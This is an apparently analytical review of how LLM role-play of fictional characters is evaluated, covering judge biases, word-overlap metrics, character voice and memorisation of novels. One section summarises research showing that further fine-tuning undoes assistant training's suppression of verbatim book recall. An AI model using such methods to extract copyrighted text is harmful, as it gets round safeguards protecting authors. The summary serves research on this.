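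GPT-4o ranked its own performances first, while people ranked them well below the other two. Wang and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favours its own style, a bias other researchers have found in LLM judges, but these scores are weak evidence for it. DeepSeek-V3, which comes from another company, put GPT-4o 5.4 points ahead of Claude, a wider margin than GPT-4o gave itself. The two models may just give high scores to the same sort of writing. (Wang and colleagues write that both DeepSeek models favoured Claude over GPT-4o, but the scores show this only for DeepSeek-R1.)

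*EvolvingWorld* raises the same question about newer models. Its main judge is Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and the two Claude 4.6 models score highest at playing characters. Opus averages 94.97 and Sonnet 89.23, followed by GPT-5.3 Chat at 85.36. The judge could be biased, or the Claude models could really be best. Opus's score has some support that Sonnet's lacks, because GPT-5.5 also ranked Opus first on CoSER's test in *MemRole*, though by less than 2 points over the OpenAI model.

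A score near the top of the scale also leaves little room to show improvement. *EvolvingWorld* gives Opus 96.7 for fidelity of speaking style. That would be hard to reconcile with a complaint that Opus's characters all sound alike, but the score may be high only because the judge was lenient.

How a scene begins can also change the ranking. When Wang and colleagues had the models continue from the first three messages in the book, every model's score rose, and Qwen-2 72B went from 2 points behind CoSER-70B to slightly ahead. Those messages apparently gave Qwen some of the guidance that CoSER-70B had got from its training.

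### Whether judges recognise the characters

To score a portrayal of Ron Weasley, a judge needs a fair idea of how Ron talks. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can identify who is speaking. The model reads a line by a named character and an unattributed reply, then estimates how likely it is that each of four characters gave the reply. It has a profile of each of the four, and the wrong options are the characters whose profiles most resemble the right one. Most of the 28,565 questions come from the novels in CoSER's dataset, and the rest come from Chinese screenplays and from videos in which experts explain a subject to people at five levels of knowledge.

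| | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% |
| Human volunteers | 90.8% |

GPT-4o, the judge that produced many of the scores in this field, did much worse than the reasoning models but much better than guessing, which would get roughly 25%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may well understate what newer judges such as GPT-5.5 can do.

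The models' scores can't be compared directly with people's, because the two groups answered different sets of questions. Zhou and colleagues started with more than 110,000 questions, then removed very short replies and every question for which a strong model, Qwen-max, gave the right speaker a probability above 50%. The models were therefore tested on questions chosen to be hard for a model, and would presumably do better on ordinary dialogue. The 20 volunteers answered only 50 questions, all of which DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence. Their score shows that people can easily answer many questions that defeat a strong model, but not how they would have done on the full set.

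Some of the answers are also wrong. In one example from *A Storm of Swords*, Kevan Lannister says "Your father had no part in that," and the other man scoffs at the idea that his father will forgive him for being a kinslayer and kingslayer. The answer key identifies the other man as Tywin Lannister, but Zhou and colleagues' own explanation correctly identifies him as Tywin's son Tyrion. The four options also include Tywin twice, once as "Lord Tywin Lannister". Mistakes like these lower every model's score, though the volunteers' results suggest they are not very common.

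In one example from *Harry Potter and the Half-Blood Prince*, Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is, and Ron replies that Harry is getting a bit obsessed with Malfoy. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 75% probability that Hermione was the one replying and 10% that it was Ron, partly because the reply's measured tone didn't fit Ron's "typically more reactive style". Zhou and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on style and too little on what is going on between the speakers.

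The judge in CoSER's test is given the speakers' names, so it wouldn't mistake Ron for Hermione. But if it associates Ron with being hot-headed, it could mark down a model for giving him the calm reply he gives in the book, and might score a model higher for making him lose his temper. The test could then reward the kind of caricature it is supposed to detect.

Models that are better at recognising characters may also be better at judging them. Three of the judges that Wang and colleagues compared also took this recognition test, and they ranked in the same order on both, with DeepSeek-R1 first, GPT-4o second and DeepSeek-V3 third. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and DeepSeek-R1 may just be the most capable of them. Training a model to play characters doesn't seem to make it better at recognising them. Two role-playing versions of ByteDance's Doubao models did worse than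 the general versions, and CoSER-8B couldn't follow the instructions well enough to produce usable answers.

### Scenes rewritten to mislead the judge

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Knowledge*, tested more directly whether judges reward stereotypes. (The paper is separate from Zhang's similarly titled study of what characters can know.) They took performances of CoSER scenes and had DeepSeek-R1 pick out two to four stereotypes from each character's profile, thoughts and situation, then rewrite 5% to 10% of the dialogue to bring them out. They counted the judge as misled if it scored the new version at least 10 points higher than the original.

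Even when the dialogue had not been rewritten, the score rose that much in up to 15% of cases, so the judges' scores were evidently not very stable.

| Judge | No rewrite | Stereotypes added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 15% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4% | 7% |
| QwQ 32B | 15% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 20% |

The stereotypes raised the rate for all five judges, but for four of them the increase was only 2 or 3 percentage points. DeepSeek-R1's increase was larger. The experiment used 400 items, divided between role-play, creative writing and mathematics, so a difference of 2 or 3 points amounts to a few scenes. The table therefore doesn't support Li and colleagues' statement that the bias "strongly affects" both ordinary and reasoning models.

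Some of the higher scores may also have been deserved. Li and colleagues describe the added behaviour as conflicting with the context, but they asked for stereotypes that would "naturally manifest" in the scene and for reasonable changes, so some of the rewriting may have improved a bland performance. If a model plays Mr. Bennet without irony, adding a sarcastic remark brings him closer to Austen's character, and a judge should score him higher. To show that judges reward caricature, the researchers would have needed people to confirm that the new versions were less faithful.

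Li and colleagues found a much larger effect when they rewrote the performance to include two to four key events from the original conversation. This raised the score by at least 10 points in 45% of cases with QwQ 32B as the judge and 43% with DeepSeek-R1. Adding surface features of the original, such as props, mannerisms and turns of phrase, raised it by that much in 33% and 30% of cases, respectively.

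Li and colleagues consider this a bias towards the reference answer, though the judges were partly following instructions, since one of CoSER's four dimensions explicitly rewards similarity to the original. Either way, a model that remembers what happens in a scene can gain many points without playing the characters any better, while a model that takes the scene somewhere new will probably lose some, even if the characters behave just as the author might have written them.

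DeepSeek-R1 agreed with human raters more often than any other judge did, and almost as often when it couldn't see the original conversation. If it judges nearly as well without the original and is easily swayed when it has it, researchers might do better to leave the original out. GPT-4o, however, agreed with human raters less often without the original.

Li and colleagues also tested whether judges find the right number of flaws by giving them role-play dialogues with up to 20 known flaws. When a judge had to assess every dimension at once, it never listed more than about 15. Asking about one dimension at a time, as CoSER does, removed this limit, but the judges then reported one or two flaws even when there were none. By CoSER's formula, one or two imaginary flaws of moderate severity would lower a score by 15 to 30 points.

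This fits a check by Wang and colleagues, who had DeepSeek-R1 score the novelists' original dialogue from 100 scenes and GPT-4o's performances of the same scenes, without a reference to compare either with. The original dialogue scored 85.1 and the performances 76.2. The judge's preference for the originals is reassuring, but it still deducted points from dialogue that is faithful by definition.

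*EvolvingWorld* divides the judge's work even further, into 20 measures, with a separate request for each that includes only the material needed for that measure. Claude 4.6 Opus averaged as high as 99 on some measures, so this judge, at least, doesn't seem to invent flaws in every performance.

### Comparing performances side by side

A judge that scores one performance at a time may draw the line between a 7 and an 8 differently each time. In *CPO*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that comparing performances is easier, both for people and for models. They collected five replies to each of 50 conversations and had both people and LLM judges score them. Showing the LLM judge all five replies together, rather than one by one, improved the correlation between its scores and the human scores by 15% for Qwen2.5 72B, 21% for GPT-4o and 25% for DeepSeek-R1.

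These percentages measure how much the correlation improved, so they can't be compared with the agreement rates in CoSER. Ye and colleagues also ran a more comparable experiment, in which five people read 200 pairs of longer conversations and voted for the better one in each pair. DeepSeek-R1 picked the same conversation 73.9% of the time when all five agreed, and matched the majority less often when they were divided.

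DeepSeek-R1 chose the winner in about three-quarters of the clear cases in both studies, although one used scenes from mostly English-language novels and the other used mainly Chinese conversations with a simulated user. Differences in taste can't explain the remaining quarter in Ye and colleagues' experiment, because all five readers had preferred the conversation that DeepSeek-R1 didn't choose.

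People often do disagree about role-play, however. In a third experiment, three graduate students compared conversations by differently trained models and chose a winner or declared a tie. Ye and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often two raters agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The students' kappa was 0.473, which is usually considered moderate. If wins, losses and ties had been equally common, two students would have agreed about 65% of the time.

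The same calculation for CoSER's judges, whose chance level was 50%, gives 0.37 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for DeepSeek-R1. The comparison with the students is rough and favors the judges, because Wang and colleagues had removed the close calls. Still, it suggests that a good judge may agree with a reader about as well as readers agree with each other, but that GPT-4o probably doesn't.

These errors matter more when researchers use a judge to train a model as well as to test it. Ye and colleagues trained small models with rewards from Qwen2.5 72B, which compared groups of replies. DeepSeek-R1, the judge used for testing, rated the trained models higher, and so did the students, but by a smaller margin. The large improvements that Sun and colleagues and others got by training on a judge's scores may also shrink when people judge the replies.

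## Whether authentic dialogue gives a model the character's own voice

LLM judges disagree about which model plays a character best. Another way to compare models is to count the words their lines share with the novelist's, which requires no judge. By this measure, the models that Wang and colleagues trained for CoSER score far higher than every other model they tested. It is harder to tell whether the CoSER models sound like Heathcliff or Mrs. Micawber in particular, or just like people in novels.

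### What shared words measure

The two usual counts are BLEU and ROUGE-L. Suppose Dickens had given Mrs. Micawber the line "My family may talk, but I will never leave Mr. Micawber." (He didn't.) Two models play the scene and write these lines instead:

| Reply | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "I will never leave Mr. Micawber, because we support each other." | 46 | 55 |
| "Desert him? The father of my twins? Never!" | 0 | 21 |

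BLEU measures how much of the reply also occurs in the original, counting single words and runs of two, three and four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\right)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the reply's $n$-word runs that appear in the original, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the reply and the original. The first factor lowers the score of a reply that is shorter than the original. The first reply shares the run "I will never leave Mr. Micawber", so 6 of its 11 words match, as do 5 of its 10 pairs, 4 of its 9 triples and 3 of its 8 four-word runs. That gives a score of 0.46, or 46 out of 100. The second reply shares only "my" and "never", which aren't next to each other, so it scores 0.

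ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Its common form gives a score of $2L/(c + r)$, where $L$ is the number of words in that series and $c$ and $r$ are the word counts of the two texts. The first reply scores 12/22 and the second scores 4/19.

Both measures score the marriage counsellor's reply higher, although the second reply sounds much more like Mrs. Micawber. They pick up names, stock phrases and vocabulary, but they miss rhythm and evasiveness and give no credit for a line she might well have said but didn't. Over hundreds of scenes, a model that uses the novelist's turns of phrase will still match more often than one that doesn't, so a high average is some evidence that the model has captured the wording. The score of a single line is very weak evidence of this.

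### A large gain in wording

These are the averages on CoSER's test, where all the comparison models date from 2024 or earlier:

| Model | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| CoSER-70B | 10.10 | 14.78 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 4.82 | 10.98 |
| CoSER-8B | 9.40 | 14.21 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 4.59 | 10.18 |
| Doubao-pro | 6.38 | 12.95 |
| GPT-4o | 5.90 | 12.11 |

Training on authentic dialogue roughly doubled BLEU at both model sizes. The best of the other models, ByteDance's Doubao-pro, scored far lower. Chance can't explain the difference, since CoSER-70B's score varied by only 0.04 between runs and GPT-4o's by 0.16. The inner thoughts in the training data, some of which Claude wrote, don't explain it either, since versions of the two models trained without them scored 9.18 and 9.65.

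CoSER-8B nearly matches CoSER-70B on BLEU, which is a little suspicious because human raters put it more than two points lower on a ten-point scale. Some of the BLEU gain may come from length. The CoSER models learned to answer briefly, as characters in novels do, and BLEU penalises a model that pads the right phrase with extra sentences. Short lines do make a portrayal more like the book, but they would also make it more like most other books, so they are weak evidence that a model has learned a particular character's voice.

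### Characters from books left out of training

If the models had only learned the speech of particular characters, the benefit should disappear for books they didn't train on. Wang and colleagues report GPT-4o's scores for character fidelity separately for the two groups of books:

| Model | Books used in training | Books left out |
|---|---|---|
| CoSER-70B | 45.82 | 51.67 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 42.67 | 44.78 |
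| CoSER-8B | 45.78 | 48.03 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 39.05 | 41.38 |
| GPT-4o | 47.10 | 49.90 |

CoSER-70B scored almost 6 points higher on the books it had not trained on, but 20 of the 21 models scored higher on those books, so the scenes were probably easier. Comparing the CoSER models with the LLaMA models before training is more informative. Training raised the 8B model's score by 6.7 points on both groups of books, and the 70B model's score by 3.2 points on the books used in training and 6.9 on the others. The gain in fidelity therefore carries over to new books, as does the gain in the overall average. CoSER-70B's lead over GPT-4o on the new books is less certain, because it is only 1.8 points and CoSER-70B's own score varied by 2.5 between runs.

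This result is good news for anyone who wants to use the model with a new book, but it weakens the claim about voice. Training can't have taught the model how a character talks if it included none of that character's lines, though some characters in the left-out books may also speak in other books from the same series. Otherwise, the model must have either become better at working out a voice from the prompt or learned a way of speaking that suits characters in general. BLEU scores might help to distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues don't report them for the two groups of books.

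*A Persona Dialogue Dataset of Lesser-Known Characters* (Uehara and Inaba, 2025) did make that comparison. Crowdworkers collected dialogue and descriptions for 608 characters from 96 novels on a Japanese self-publishing site. Most of the novels have no Wikipedia article, so a model is unlikely to know the characters already. The researchers fine-tuned a Japanese version of LLaMA 3.1 8B and had it write a character's next line, given the profile, the conversation so far and up to five examples of earlier dialogue. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the style of the lines from 1 to 5.

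| Model | BLEU, characters in training | BLEU, new characters | Style, characters in training | Style, new characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 8B | 0.83 | 1.32 | 3.68 | 3.79 |
| LLaMA 8B, fine-tuned | 3.98 | 2.30 | 4.55 | 4.25 |
| GPT-4o | 1.03 | 3.57 | 4.73 | 4.69 |

Fine-tuning raised BLEU by 3.2 points for characters in the training data and by 1.0 point for new ones. Style also improved about twice as much for the first group. So the model seems to have learned something about how those particular characters talk, as well as something more general. This is probably the best evidence that an author's dialogue can teach a model an individual voice.

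GPT-4o still scored higher on style for both groups, without any of this training. BLEU can also be unstable when there is so little overlap. When Uehara and Inaba removed the profile from GPT-4o's prompt, its BLEU for the first group rose from 1.03 to 3.04, while its style score hardly moved. Human readers rated the fine-tuned model only to compare its lines with and without a profile, so their ratings don't measure what fine-tuning added.

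### Giving every model some of the author's lines

A model that starts a scene cold has to guess how the author would write it. Wang and colleagues' experiments with the three opening messages and with an earlier conversation of the character's show what changes when it has some of the author's lines:

| | No lines from the book | Three opening messages | An earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
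| BLEU, CoSER-70B | 10.10 | 13.46 | 17.22 |
| BLEU, LLaMA 3.1 70B | 4.82 | 8.74 | 5.45 |
| BLEU, GPT-4o | 5.90 | 12.32 | 7.20 |
| Fidelity, CoSER-70B | 48.75 | 59.97 | 54.86 |
| Fidelity, LLaMA 3.1 70B | 43.72 | 54.18 | 46.21 |
| Fidelity, GPT-4o | 48.95 | 62.30 | 47.11 |

Given three opening messages, GPT-4o almost caught up with CoSER-70B on BLEU and passed it by 2.3 points on fidelity. The messages show what the scene is about as well as how people talk in it, so they would raise any model's overlap with the original. But LLaMA 70B got the same messages and stayed 4.7 points behind CoSER-70B on BLEU. GPT-4o apparently picked up much of the author's wording from a very small sample, which supports the view that a strong model mainly needs good material. Its lead on fidelity is modest, given that both models' fidelity scores varied by about 1.5 points between runs in the main test.

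An earlier conversation shows how the character talks without revealing what happens in the current scene. When GPT-4o was given one, its fidelity score fell by 1.8 points, about as much as it varied between runs. Adding summaries of three of the character's past experiences raised the score to 51.12, but with ten it was only 49.89, so there is no clear sign that the summaries helped.

CoSER-70B's large gain suggested that training on authentic dialogue teaches a model to use such examples, but the small CoSER model's results complicate this. The earlier conversation raised its BLEU from 9.40 to 13.64, meaning it used many more of the novelist's words, but its fidelity, as scored by GPT-4o, rose by only 0.4 points.

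Wang and colleagues also ran a small experiment to test whether authentic dialogue matters. They fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B once on the novelists' dialogue for 200 scenes and once on dialogue that GPT-4o had written for such scenes, then tested both models on 100 new scenes. The model trained on the novelists' dialogue averaged 55.3, and the one trained on GPT-4o's dialogue averaged 54.7.

They present this as evidence that authentic dialogue is better, but the gap is too small to support that. In the main test, which had twice as many scenes, CoSER-8B's average varied by 0.56 between runs and LLaMA 8B's by 1.20. The experiment also can't show that the two kinds of data are equally good, because 200 conversations are less than 1% of CoSER's dataset. And GPT-4o wrote its dialogue by acting out scenes from the books, so even the synthetic data drew heavily on the novelists' work. BLEU scores would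 have been more informative about voice, but Wang and colleagues give only the overall averages.

### The author's manner and the character's voice

Mrs. Micawber's speech has some traits common to characters in novels, some common to Dickens's characters, and some of her own. A model could learn the first two kinds without learning the third.

Models can learn an author's style. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model from scratch on the works of each of eight authors. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. The researchers used the same method to confirm that Ruth Plumly Thompson, not L. Frank Baum, wrote the fifteenth *Oz* book. In *Generation, Evaluation, and Explanation of Novelists' Styles with Single-Token Prompts*, Rezaei, Rajaei Moghadam and colleagues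 (2025) fine-tuned models to write sentences like those of Dickens, Austen, Twain and others. A classifier trained on the real novels detected the authors' distinctive patterns in the generated sentences.

Imitating an individual voice can be difficult for general models. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports that imitations by the weaker models it tested, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, formed clusters clearly separate from human writing. The paper also says that a high similarity score alone doesn't show that an imitation is good.

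CoSER's BLEU scores can't separate an author's style from a character's voice. They compare a performance with the original scene, so they would rise if a model made everyone in *Pride and Prejudice* talk in neat, ironic sentences. To isolate Elizabeth Bennet's voice, a researcher would have to check whether the model's Elizabeth sounds more like Austen's Elizabeth than like Austen's Jane or Lydia. *EvolvingWorld* partly addresses this by giving its judge examples of the character's speech from the book when scoring speaking style, but it doesn't test whether the same lines would suit another character in the book equally well.

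*Back in Style* (2026) tests whether simulated users of a chatbot have distinct styles. It combines everything a simulated user says in a conversation, measures how often each sequence of two to four letters occurs, and checks how well these frequencies distinguish one persona from another. Such sequences mostly reflect spelling, word endings and small words like "the" and "but", so they depend less on the topic than whole words do. The same method could compare the lines a model writes for Elizabeth with those of every speaker in the novel.

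### How distinct the voices are in the books

A model can only reproduce differences between characters' voices that the author wrote into their dialogue. The critic Mikhail Bakhtin valued novels in which characters speak in their own voices instead of only expressing the author's views, and researchers have since measured how often writers achieve this.

Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) studied 28 English-language editions of novels, most from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, in *Distinguishing Fictional Voices*. They pooled a character's lines from one chapter, about 21 lines on average, and used programs to compare them with the pooled lines of each character in the rest of the book. The best program rated the right character as more similar than a randomly chosen other character 81.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its results ranged from 68% to 91% across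 novels.

When the program had to pick out single lines by the same character, its success rate dropped to 53.6%, barely better than guessing. The best of the four programs reached 55.1%. Most lines in a novel apparently show very little of the speaker's voice on their own, so a test of voice needs many lines from each character.

The characters can also be told apart partly by what they talk about. A program that used only meaning scored 67.3% on the pooled lines, while one designed to use only style scored 58.1%. The style program was trained on Reddit posts, where people differ in punctuation and contractions, so it may have missed differences that matter in a novel. Training on more suitable texts helps. *Improving Quotation Attribution with Fictional Character Embeddings* (2024) reports that programs trained on plays became better at telling apart the characters within a play and also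 did better on novels.

Plays have no narrator to describe the characters, so we might expect playwrights to make each character's speech more distinctive. In *Are Fictional Voices Distinguishable?*, Vishnubhotla, Hammond and Hirst (2019) found that a program could tell characters apart by their speech in plays by canonical writers such as George Bernard Shaw. Characters in plays by lesser-known writers sounded more alike.

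Šeļa, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *From stage to page*, measured how much the speech of 3,301 characters in French, German, Russian and Shakespearean drama differed from that of other characters in the same play. The most distinctive characters often had an accent or dialect. Shakespeare's most distinctive character by this measure was Captain Fluellen, the Welshman in *Henry V* who refers to "Edward the Plack Prince of Wales". A model could imitate Fluellen by changing a few consonants, but it could just as easily change too many and make him a caricature.

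Characters with large parts tended to be less distinctive. Šeļa and colleagues think this is partly because lead characters set the dominant style of a play and may inherit more of the author's own voice. If the same is true of novels, a model that has learned Austen's style already sounds somewhat like Elizabeth Bennet, and the difference between the author's style and the character's voice matters more for minor characters like Mrs. Micawber. Users presumably prefer to talk to lead characters, so a general improvement in style may be more useful to them than it first appears.

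### Recognising a character with the name hidden

If a portrayal has the right voice, a reader should be able to recognise the character without the name. Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim (2025), in *When Harry Meets Superman*, show how this test can reward the wrong thing. They took LLaMA 3.1 8B and had it write conversations between pairs of characters from short biographies, both before and after fine-tuning it on film dialogue. A judge, another fine-tuned LLaMA model, then read one speaker's lines and picked that speaker's biography from three similar ones. These are the results when the judge saw nothing about the other speaker:

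| Source of the lines | Right biography chosen | Rare words from the biography that reappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Original film dialogue | 57.7% | 5.84% |
| LLaMA 8B, fine-tuned | 51.5% | 5.18% |
| LLaMA 8B without fine-tuning | 73.5% | 40.69% |

The model without fine-tuning wrote the most recognisable characters because it copied their biographies. When told that one speaker was a petroleum engineer and the other a glider pilot who valued camaraderie, it used those same words in the dialogue. The fine-tuned model had the engineer help a pilot with a faulty engine. Its characters reused about as much of their biographies as characters in real films do, so training on authentic dialogue did fix one kind of flatness, in which characters recite their own profiles.

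The fine-tuned model's characters were harder to identify when they spoke with someone from a different story. The judge chose the right biography 70.3% of the time, averaged over all the conditions, when both speakers came from the same story, but only 49.6% of the time when they didn't, as when Harry from *When Harry Met Sally* met Superman. The rate for the model without fine-tuning fell less, from 81.6% to 69.6%. A chatbot user always comes from outside the character's story, so this weakness could matter a great deal in practice.

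People who read a mixture of original and fine-tuned dialogue with the other speaker hidden chose the right biography 35.1% of the time, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Each speaker had only about four lines in a generated conversation, and Michel and colleagues' results suggest that this is too few. The readers were also given biographies but no samples of speech, so they could match what a person said to the facts of a life but couldn't compare ways of speaking. A fan who knows how Harry talks might do much better.

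### What the trained model sounds like

When Gao and colleagues ran CoSER's test, CoSER-8B scored 30.83 for character fidelity, compared with 16.40 for the LLaMA model it was built on. They also print parts of two scenes, which give some idea of what a score like that means in practice.

In a scene from Irving Stone's *The Agony and the Ecstasy*, the ageing Michelangelo shows his friend Tommaso a wooden model of the dome of St. Peter's. Qwen2.5 7B, a general model, had the two men shake hands and then described the handshake again in almost the same words. CoSER-8B avoided this and began well, with Michelangelo asking whether the dome should be more concave. But Tommaso soon told him, "Your vision is unparalleled. Trust in your instincts," and asked how he could help. The judge scored CoSER-8B's scene lower than Qwen's, 19.50 to 26.75.

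The other scene comes from the end of *Wuthering Heights*. Heathcliff is refusing food because he longs to join Catherine in death, and the housekeeper, Nelly Dean, is worried about him. CoSER-8B's Heathcliff said he was better and thanked her. Then he asked, "Do you... do you miss me, Nelly?" She answered, "I... I do, Mr. Heathcliff," and recalled how kind he had been. In the novel, he tells her he is within sight of his heaven, and she is frightened of him.

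Gao and colleagues chose these scenes as illustrations, so the scenes don't show how often CoSER-8B behaves like this, and the larger CoSER model may do better. The Heathcliff scene is still a clear example of a model that has learned to write like a novelist without learning the character's voice. The lines are short, the speakers respond to each other, and both falter as people in novels do when they are moved. But Heathcliff and his housekeeper falter in exactly the same way, and they speak to each other as considerately as an assistant would.

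## Whether recalled lines show fidelity or memorisation

Wang and colleagues offer one line as evidence that CoSER-70B knows its characters. It comes from a scene near the end of *A Storm of Swords*, in which Lysa Arryn believes that her niece Sansa has kissed her husband, Petyr Baelish. Lysa threatens to push Sansa through the Moon Door, which opens onto a six-hundred-foot drop. When CoSER-70B played Lysa in this scene, it had her shriek, "Grown enough to be wed, wed enough to be bedded!" Wang and colleagues call the line "iconic", say that it reflects Lysa's personality and worldview, and credit the model's pretraining data for it.

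A model's recall of a character's lines may be little evidence that it can play the character. Many people can quote "To be, or not to be" without being able to play Hamlet.

### A line with no source

It isn't clear that Lysa ever says this line. Wang and colleagues don't give a chapter for it, and it doesn't appear in the extract of the original scene that they print next to the performance. That alone proves little, because the extract also omits "Will you play the coy deceiver with me?", which Lysa says in the same confrontation, according to *A Read of Ice and Fire*, Butler's (2013) chapter-by-chapter recap of the series. But the recap quotes three of Lysa's speeches without including the "iconic" line, and a web search for the phrase found no page quoting it, which is odd for a famous line from such a widely quoted series. The line may be real but obscure, an altered version of something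 another character says, or the model's own invention.

A model could easily have invented the line. Weddings and beddings come up constantly in Martin's books, and the sentence is balanced like a proverb. A reader who knows the series might well take it for a quotation. If a model did invent it, the line would be a decent imitation of how people in Westeros talk, but not an example of recall.

Even if the line is real, it is weak evidence that training on authentic dialogue helps. The chapter is the last before the epilogue, so it should fall within the final tenth of the book, which Wang and colleagues kept out of training. By their own account, the model had learned the line before they trained it. They also print only CoSER-70B's version of the scene, so readers can't see whether the original LLaMA model would have produced the line too.

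The rest of the performance is better evidence of what the model had learned. The model's Sansa admits to "one kiss" and later claims never to have been kissed, whereas in the book she truthfully insists that Petyr kissed her. The model's Lysa sets off a wind-up knight that appears in neither the extract nor Butler's recap. But she also tells Sansa, "You and your mother, you both drove me to this." The line is not especially quotable, yet it expresses what torments Lysa, who has never forgiven her sister Catelyn for being the one Petyr loved. Although the model may have inferred this from the profile, it is a more convincing sign of fidelity than the line about being wed and bedded.

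### How much of a book a model remembers

The model underneath CoSER-70B certainly remembers a great deal of some novels. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each stop, they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

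$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

Here $z_t$ is the $t$-th token of the passage. The product is tiny unless the model gives every token a probability close to 1. At 90% per token, $p$ is only about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a continuation as memorised if $p$ was at least 0.1%, then measured how much of the book these continuations covered. As a check, they ran the test on four books published after LLaMA 3.1's training, and it picked up only copyright notices and popular quotations.

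| Share of the book memorised | LLaMA 3.1 70B | LLaMA 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* | 94.9% | 0.7% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 84.2% | 56.9% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 81.2% | 16.2% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 39.4% | 0.8% |
| *Catch-22* | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| *A Little Life* | 0.5% | 0.03% |

Given only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the 70B model reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. It had memorised much less of most of the 200 books. *A Storm of Swords* was not one of the 200, but the figure for *A Game of Thrones*, the first book in the series, makes it plausible that the model has memorised parts of the Moon Door chapter.

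Famous lines also appear in training text outside the book. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, yet Cooper and colleagues found that it could complete well-known quotations from one of the test books. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, both of which include passages that people often quote online. A model can therefore learn a signature line from a quotation site and little else about the character, so the more famous a line is, the weaker the evidence it gives of fidelity.

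A model might also predict some of an author's sentences from her style alone. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) allows for this by setting a separate threshold for each book, using a similar book the model can't have been trained on. For *The Hunger Games*, the comparison book is *Sunrise on the Reaping*, Suzanne Collins's 2025 prequel. The same pair would make a good test of role-play, because Haymitch Abernathy appears in both and a model that sounded like him in scenes from the prequel couldn't be reciting his lines from it.

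### How fine-tuning can release remembered text

Cooper and colleagues tested the pretrained version of LLaMA, while Wang and colleagues started from the Instruct version. Assistant training makes a model much less likely to recite books, but Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that further training can undo this.

The researchers divided novels into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt's plot, and trained models to turn the summaries back into the original text. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from other books and collected 100 attempts at each excerpt. They measured the share of a book's words that the attempts reproduced in runs of at least five words, excluding phrases already in the summary.

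After further training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced an average of 48.5% of the text of books by other authors. Before this training, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.4% of the test books and never more than 26 words in a row. The models must have learned the text in pretraining, because Murakami's novels don't contain it. About three-quarters of the recovered words were in runs of five to nine, roughly the length of a character's signature line. The total also counts anything that appeared in any of 100 attempts, so a user who asks once would see far less.

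The results for LLaMA 3.1 405B, a larger model from the family that CoSER uses, show the effect of each stage of training:

| Version of LLaMA 3.1 405B | Share of the book reproduced |
|---|---|
| Pretrained | up to 92.0% |
| Instruct | 10.5–24.5% |
| Instruct, then trained on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

Assistant training had evidently hidden the text without erasing it. When Liu and colleagues tested recall of *The Handmaid's Tale*, training on Virginia Woolf's novels recovered about as much of the text as training on Murakami's, while training on simple machine-written stories recovered very little. They attribute this to overlap with pretraining. A model that stored the novels during pretraining can do well in the later training by recalling them, which encourages recall in general. It can't do this with newly generated stories because it has no stored copy of them.

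CoSER's training is similar in form, since it also teaches a model to turn a description of a scene into the author's words. Some of the apparent improvement in acting could therefore be better recall. This could be true even for books that Wang and colleagues left out of training, since training on one author can lead a model to reproduce memorised text by another. The popularity of CoSER's books makes this more likely, because Liu and colleagues found that models reproduced more of a book when it had more Goodreads ratings (a correlation of 0.70).

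But recall probably isn't the main reason the CoSER models' wording is closer to the novelists'. Their dialogue overlaps far too little with the original for them to be reciting whole scenes. Training also raised this overlap almost as much in the 8B model as in the 70B model, although the smaller LLaMA had memorised much less of most books. If recall explained the gain, the larger model should have gained much more. The small model could still remember short phrases, which a test of 50-token continuations would miss. But in the web novels Uehara and Inaba used, which a model is unlikely to have memorised, fine-tuning also brought new characters' wording closer to the original. To settle the question for CoSER, researchers could search performances by CoSER-70B and LLaMA 70B for runs of words that match the books.

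Recall also matters for copyright. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model could legally count as a copy of a book it has memorised, though fair use might protect the model. Liu and colleagues argue that the fair use defence is weaker because the text is easy to extract.

### The right line at the right moment

Littlefinger has a line in the Moon Door chapter that readers remember. He calms Lysa by assuring her he has loved only one woman, and she asks him to swear it. He says "Only Cat," meaning her sister Catelyn, and pushes Lysa through the door.

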